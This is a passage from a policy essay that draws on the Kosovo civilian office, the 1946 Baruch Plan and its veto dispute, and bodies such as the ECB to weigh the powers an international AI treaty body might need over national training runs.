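The office left some of the hardest work undone. Serbia had never accepted the plan, and a new municipality for the Serbs of northern Mitrovica existed mostly on paper. Feith also came close to an agreement on an association of Serb municipalities but didn't get one. He conceded that "a greater willingness to use our remaining authority" might have settled the matter long ago. His restraint probably made it easier to leave on time, but one drawback was that Serbia and Kosovo were still negotiating the dispute years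 later.

An AI body could borrow the idea of supervision that ends when a country has finished an agreed list of tasks. The body itself could hardly close, because new training runs would keep coming. But it could stop requiring its approval for each run in a country once that country's regulator had competent staff, secure data centres to inspect and a record of refusing unsafe plans. This would work only if the government wanted its authority back enough to build such a regulator. A government happy to let foreigners take the blame for refusals would have no reason to finish the list.

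### The atomic authority that nobody could veto

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Bernard Baruch, its representative on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all atomic activities dangerous to world security and license the rest. He said in his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), that national atomic agencies should be subordinate to this authority as far as its work required. Running a dangerous project without its licence would be a punishable offence, as would illegally possessing a bomb.

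Any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto a punishment. Baruch proposed that the Council still decide what to do about a violation, but that the permanent members give up their veto on this one subject. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," he said. He argued that there would be no time for long discussions, since a country that seized one of the authority's plants might build a bomb within twelve months.

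Baruch had added the punishments himself. According to a 1972 study for the US House of Representatives, available on GovInfo, officials and scientists had drafted an earlier version that was mainly a warning system, giving other countries about a year to respond if one seized a plant. The drafters unanimously opposed the punishments, apparently because they thought them unworkable in the political circumstances, but President Truman approved them.

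The clause also reversed American policy. When governments negotiated the UN Charter, the United States had insisted on a veto because it would not let an outside body send its troops into action. In 1946 it defended the change by arguing that states would be giving up the veto freely, by treaty, and only for atomic energy. An American memorandum also suggested getting around a deadlock by counting certain preparations for an atomic attack as an "armed attack" that justified self-defence. MIRI's draft treaty similarly lets a state strike a data centre without the council's permission.

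At the UN Security Council's *Hundred and sixth meeting* (1947), the Soviet representative Andrei Gromyko called the American proposals one-sided, saying they would preserve the American monopoly and postpone a ban on atomic weapons indefinitely. The Charter required the great powers to agree on sanctions, and he saw removing the veto as an attack on the foundations of the United Nations. He also complained that removing it assumed the great powers would be the ones to cheat.

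Gromyko did agree that violators should be punished and that the inspection body could make some decisions by majority vote. But the Soviet position on inspections was much more restrictive. The House study reports that the Soviet Union would accept periodic visits to declared sites but opposed stationing inspectors in a country permanently.

The Atomic Energy Commission approved a report based largely on the American plan at the end of 1946, by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the Soviet veto in the Security Council then blocked the plan, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. The article also gives reason to doubt that a different voting rule would have saved the plan, since Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko later wrote that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up.

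An AI treaty could use a narrower version of Baruch's clause, under which no state could veto a finding about its own conduct. MIRI's draft has no such clause. A state could keep its veto over other matters, such as changes to the treaty, so it would have less to fear than the Soviet Union did.

The clause would still depend on the leading states accepting limits at the same time. Baruch offered to dispose of American bombs only once the control system worked, so the Soviet Union would have had to stop its programme while the United States still had an arsenal. Truman wrote to him that the United States should not throw away its gun until it was sure nobody else could arm. A treaty that let the United States keep training frontier models while inspectors shut down Chinese runs would meet the same objection, even if its voting rules were fair.

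The length of the American lead also mattered. The House study reports that two of the government's scientific advisers expected the Soviet Union to need three or four years to build a bomb, while the general in charge of the American project thought twenty years was more likely. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb in 1949. A government that expects to stay ahead for twenty years has little reason to bargain, so the much shorter American lead in AI improves the prospects for a treaty in this one respect.

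### Borrowing functions instead of institutions

| | High Representative | European Central Bank | International Civilian Office | Baruch's authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | The parties signed a vague mandate in 1995; the claim to binding powers came two years later | EU governments agreed to detailed rules; countries outside the euro can opt in | Kosovo accepted the plan and put the office in its constitution | The Soviet Union refused |
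| What it could overrule | Laws, government decisions and elected officials | National decisions on bank licences, and the choice of bank managers | Laws and officials | National permission for dangerous atomic projects |
| Who enforces | Bosnian officials, with pressure from outside states | National authorities and courts | Untested, since it never used its powers | The Security Council, without a veto |
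| End or appeal | The Steering Board decides when to close the office; no court can reinstate a dismissed official | Internal review, then two EU courts | Closed in 2012 after the steering group's assessment | Baruch's speech provided for neither |

Brad Smith and Natasha Crampton, two Microsoft executives, argue in the foreword to Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) that the functions AI governance needs matter more than which institution is the best analogy. The collection has case studies of bodies for aviation, nuclear energy, physics, climate science and finance. Microsoft draws four functions from them: managing global risks, setting common standards, building scientific agreement, and widening access to AI.

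None of these functions involves overruling a government, and none of the bodies in the case studies can cancel a national licence. Microsoft develops and sells AI, so it has an interest in leaving out the power to overrule governments. However, few international bodies have that power, so there are few examples to study.

The advice is useful here because the OHR combines so many functions. To stop a training run, an AI body mainly needs the power to cancel a government's decision with immediate effect in domestic law. It could do without the right to define its own powers and the power to dismiss politicians.

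But a function that works in one institution may not work in another. The ECB can withdraw banks' licences because national courts accept EU law, and the High Representative's annulments had force when outside states backed them. The Institute for Law & AI says that people who model AI bodies on decades-old organisations often underestimate how much world politics has changed. Governments now tend to extend existing rules and institutions instead of founding new ones.

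The institute also asks whether an AI body might need to combine functions, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does by both promoting nuclear energy and guarding against its misuse. A good argument for this is that a body that itself supplied chips or access to models would depend less on its members to reward compliance.
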